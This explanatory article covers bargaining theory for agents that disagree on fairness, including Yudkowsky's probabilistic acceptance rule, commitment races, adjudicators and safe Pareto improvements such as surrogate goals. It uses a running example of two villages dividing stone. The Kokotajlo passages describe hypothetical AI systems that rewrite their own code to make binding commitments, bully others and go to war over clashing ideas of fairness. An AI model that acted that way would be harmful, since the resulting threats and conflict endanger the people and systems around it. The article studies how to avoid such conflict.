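Suppose the upstream village asks for 6⅔ loads because it considers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution fair, and the downstream village thinks 5 each is fair. If the downstream village always rejects offers it considers unfair, both get nothing. The page *ultimatum game* points out that two agents with this policy would get nothing even if one thought $5 was fair and the other $4.99. But an agent that accepts every offer invites others to offer it as little as possible.

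Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about decision theory and AI, proposed accepting unfair offers some of the time. If 10 each is fair and the other side wants 15, you accept with a probability just under 2/3. The other side then expects slightly less than 15 × 2/3 = 10, so it would have done better by asking for its fair share. Greedier demands should bring in less on average. If the two sides honestly disagree about what is fair, they still usually reach a deal.

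The downstream village should therefore accept the demand for 6⅔ loads with a probability just under 3/4. On average, the upstream village then gets just under 5 loads and the downstream village just under 2.5. They waste slightly more than a quarter of the ten loads, but neither village gains by its view of fairness.

The rule requires some knowledge of the other side's stakes. Suppose you think a deal is worth 15 to the other side, but it is really worth 18, and the fair deal is worth 10. If you accept the first deal two-thirds of the time, the other side gets an average of 12 by demanding it, which is more than it would get from the fair deal. An agent that isn't sure of the stakes should therefore accept less often. The rule also has to account for what the other side gets if there is no deal. If that is worth 3, the probability in the original example falls from 2/3 to 7/12.

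In an earlier version, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) suggested accepting an unfair deal only if the other side also does worse than it would in a fair one. Suppose two agents each get 8 if they fail to agree. The first thinks 12 each is fair, and the second thinks a fair split is 11 for the first and 13 for itself. They could settle on 10 for the first and 11 for the second. Each then gets less than the other thinks it deserves, so neither profits from its own idea of fairness.

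A commenter on the post noticed that the agents could do better, getting 11 and 12, if each received exactly what the other thinks it deserves. But an agent's opinion would then affect only the other's payoff, so the agent could reduce that payoff out of spite or to make a threat without losing anything itself. Yudkowsky's small penalty gives each agent a reason not to do this, but it also leaves both with less when they honestly disagree.

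### Racing to commit

An agent might try to settle the bargaining by committing to a demand before the other side does. In Chicken, a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel wins, because the other driver then does best to swerve. This can lead to a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself before it learns what the other will do. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries about AI systems that care only about the consequences of their actions and can alter their own code to make commitments. Such a system will bully others if it expects them to give in, and will give in to others' commitments if it expects resisting to turn out worse.

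If each side commits without knowing what the other has done, they may lock themselves into a conflict. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullies, but one counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying and the other any demand above the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and go to war. Kokotajlo isn't sure commitment races will be a serious problem, but thinks the stakes are high enough to take them seriously.

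Agents can have a commitment race without being in contact, because the race depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not on which acts first in time. An agent that works out another's demand before choosing its own may give way to it. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before thinking very hard, although more thought might have led them to a better agreement.

Nesov thinks that agents can prevent these races by committing to an adjudicator, the shared computation described earlier, before they work out its advice. This could work in the example of the two flood bank plans, because both villages want to join before they know which plan the adviser will choose, and neither has a particular demand to lock in yet. The scheme then depends on the losing village staying in, with nobody to hold its deposit. A village also agrees only if it thinks its chance of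 getting its preferred plan is more than 1/6, so one that already suspects it will lose may refuse.

Martín Soto, another forum writer, raised an objection to a similar proposal that also applies here. To find an arrangement that others will accept, an agent has to think about what they will do, and an agent in a commitment race may avoid this for fear of weakening its own position. The agents could still get as far as choosing an adjudicator if they start out confident enough that others will take part, or believing that the possible benefits justify the risk.

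Soto was answering a writer who suggested that agents should decide in a way that makes it safe to learn anything. Such an agent would sometimes hold course in Chicken even if it knew that the other driver had committed to doing so. With the payoffs used earlier, it could yield just under 60 per cent of the time. The other driver would then average just under the 3 it would get from a fair coin toss. But the agent would average less than 0.6, when it could get 1 by always yielding. Soto asked why it would accept that loss once it knew what the other driver would do. He also pointed out that the other driver might respond by punishing agents whose ideas of fairness differ too much from its own.

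In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni makes a related argument, though not in reply to Nesov. If both agents ignore each other's demands to avoid being bullied, they are back in the ordinary game of Chicken. If each then thinks the other is 60 per cent likely to yield, both hold course and crash, although both chose sensibly given their beliefs.

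Agents with beliefs like these may also refuse to follow a neutral adviser. Suppose two agents can share 10 but get nothing if their demands clash. An adviser would recommend 5 each, but one agent is considering an unconditional demand for 7. It should make the demand if it thinks there is more than a 5/7 chance that the other will settle for 3. DiGiovanni expects most capable agents to make fair demands, because more of the agents they meet will accept such demands, but he doesn't think anyone can count on every capable agent to make them.

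He makes a similar objection to Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal, which works only if both agents agree to use it. An agent that expects the other to back down may not want to take part, because the other could demand more if it knew disagreement would be less harmful.

*Boomerang*, a proposal on the same forum, would make commitments binding only after a delay. When the delay ended, each agent could confirm or withdraw its commitment based on what the others had done. This could prevent some accidental clashes between agents who can see each other's commitments. But if others know that an agent will back down whenever demands clash, they have a reason to demand more from it.

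### Making disagreement less costly

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches conflict between AI systems, is working on safe Pareto improvements, a method that doesn't require the two sides to agree on what is fair. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves them all better off, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea. In the main examples, the agents make the same demands as before but reduce the damage that a failed negotiation would cause.

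An agent that expects threats could limit the damage they do by adopting a surrogate goal, a new goal whose failure would do little harm. It would respond to threats against this goal exactly as it would to threats against what it really cares about. Someone who wants to threaten the agent then has just as much to gain by threatening the surrogate goal. If the agent refuses and the other side carries out that threat, the damage is much smaller.

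Another way is for each agent to submit a renegotiation program, which bargains as the agent would have anyway but proposes a less harmful outcome if the demands clash. If both programs propose the same outcome, both accept it. Without having to decide whose demand is fair, the villages might use such programs to agree in advance that if they can't settle on how to share the repair work, they will each go home instead of wrecking the other's sluices.

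But making disagreement less harmful can encourage agents to demand more. In the earlier example, suppose clashing demands would leave each side with 2 instead of nothing. An agent should then demand 7 if it thinks the other is more than 60 per cent likely to give in, down from about 71 per cent. An agent might therefore agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if its taking part would not change the other's demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk is still studying what conditions agents would insist on, and how they could show they had met them.

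The agents also have to choose the same improvement, and they may prefer different ones. The organisation cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues, which gives conditions under which each agent prefers to use a particular kind of renegotiation program. Each agent then does at least as well as if it had given in completely to the others' demands. Of the ten loads of stone, the upstream village would get at least 5 and the downstream village at least 3⅓, the share each would get under the other's idea of fairness. The result depends on assumptions about what the agents believe and can verify, some of which the organisation hopes to relax. If those assumptions don't hold, the villages may need an adviser to choose their fallback, even if they can't accept anyone's advice on how to divide the stone.
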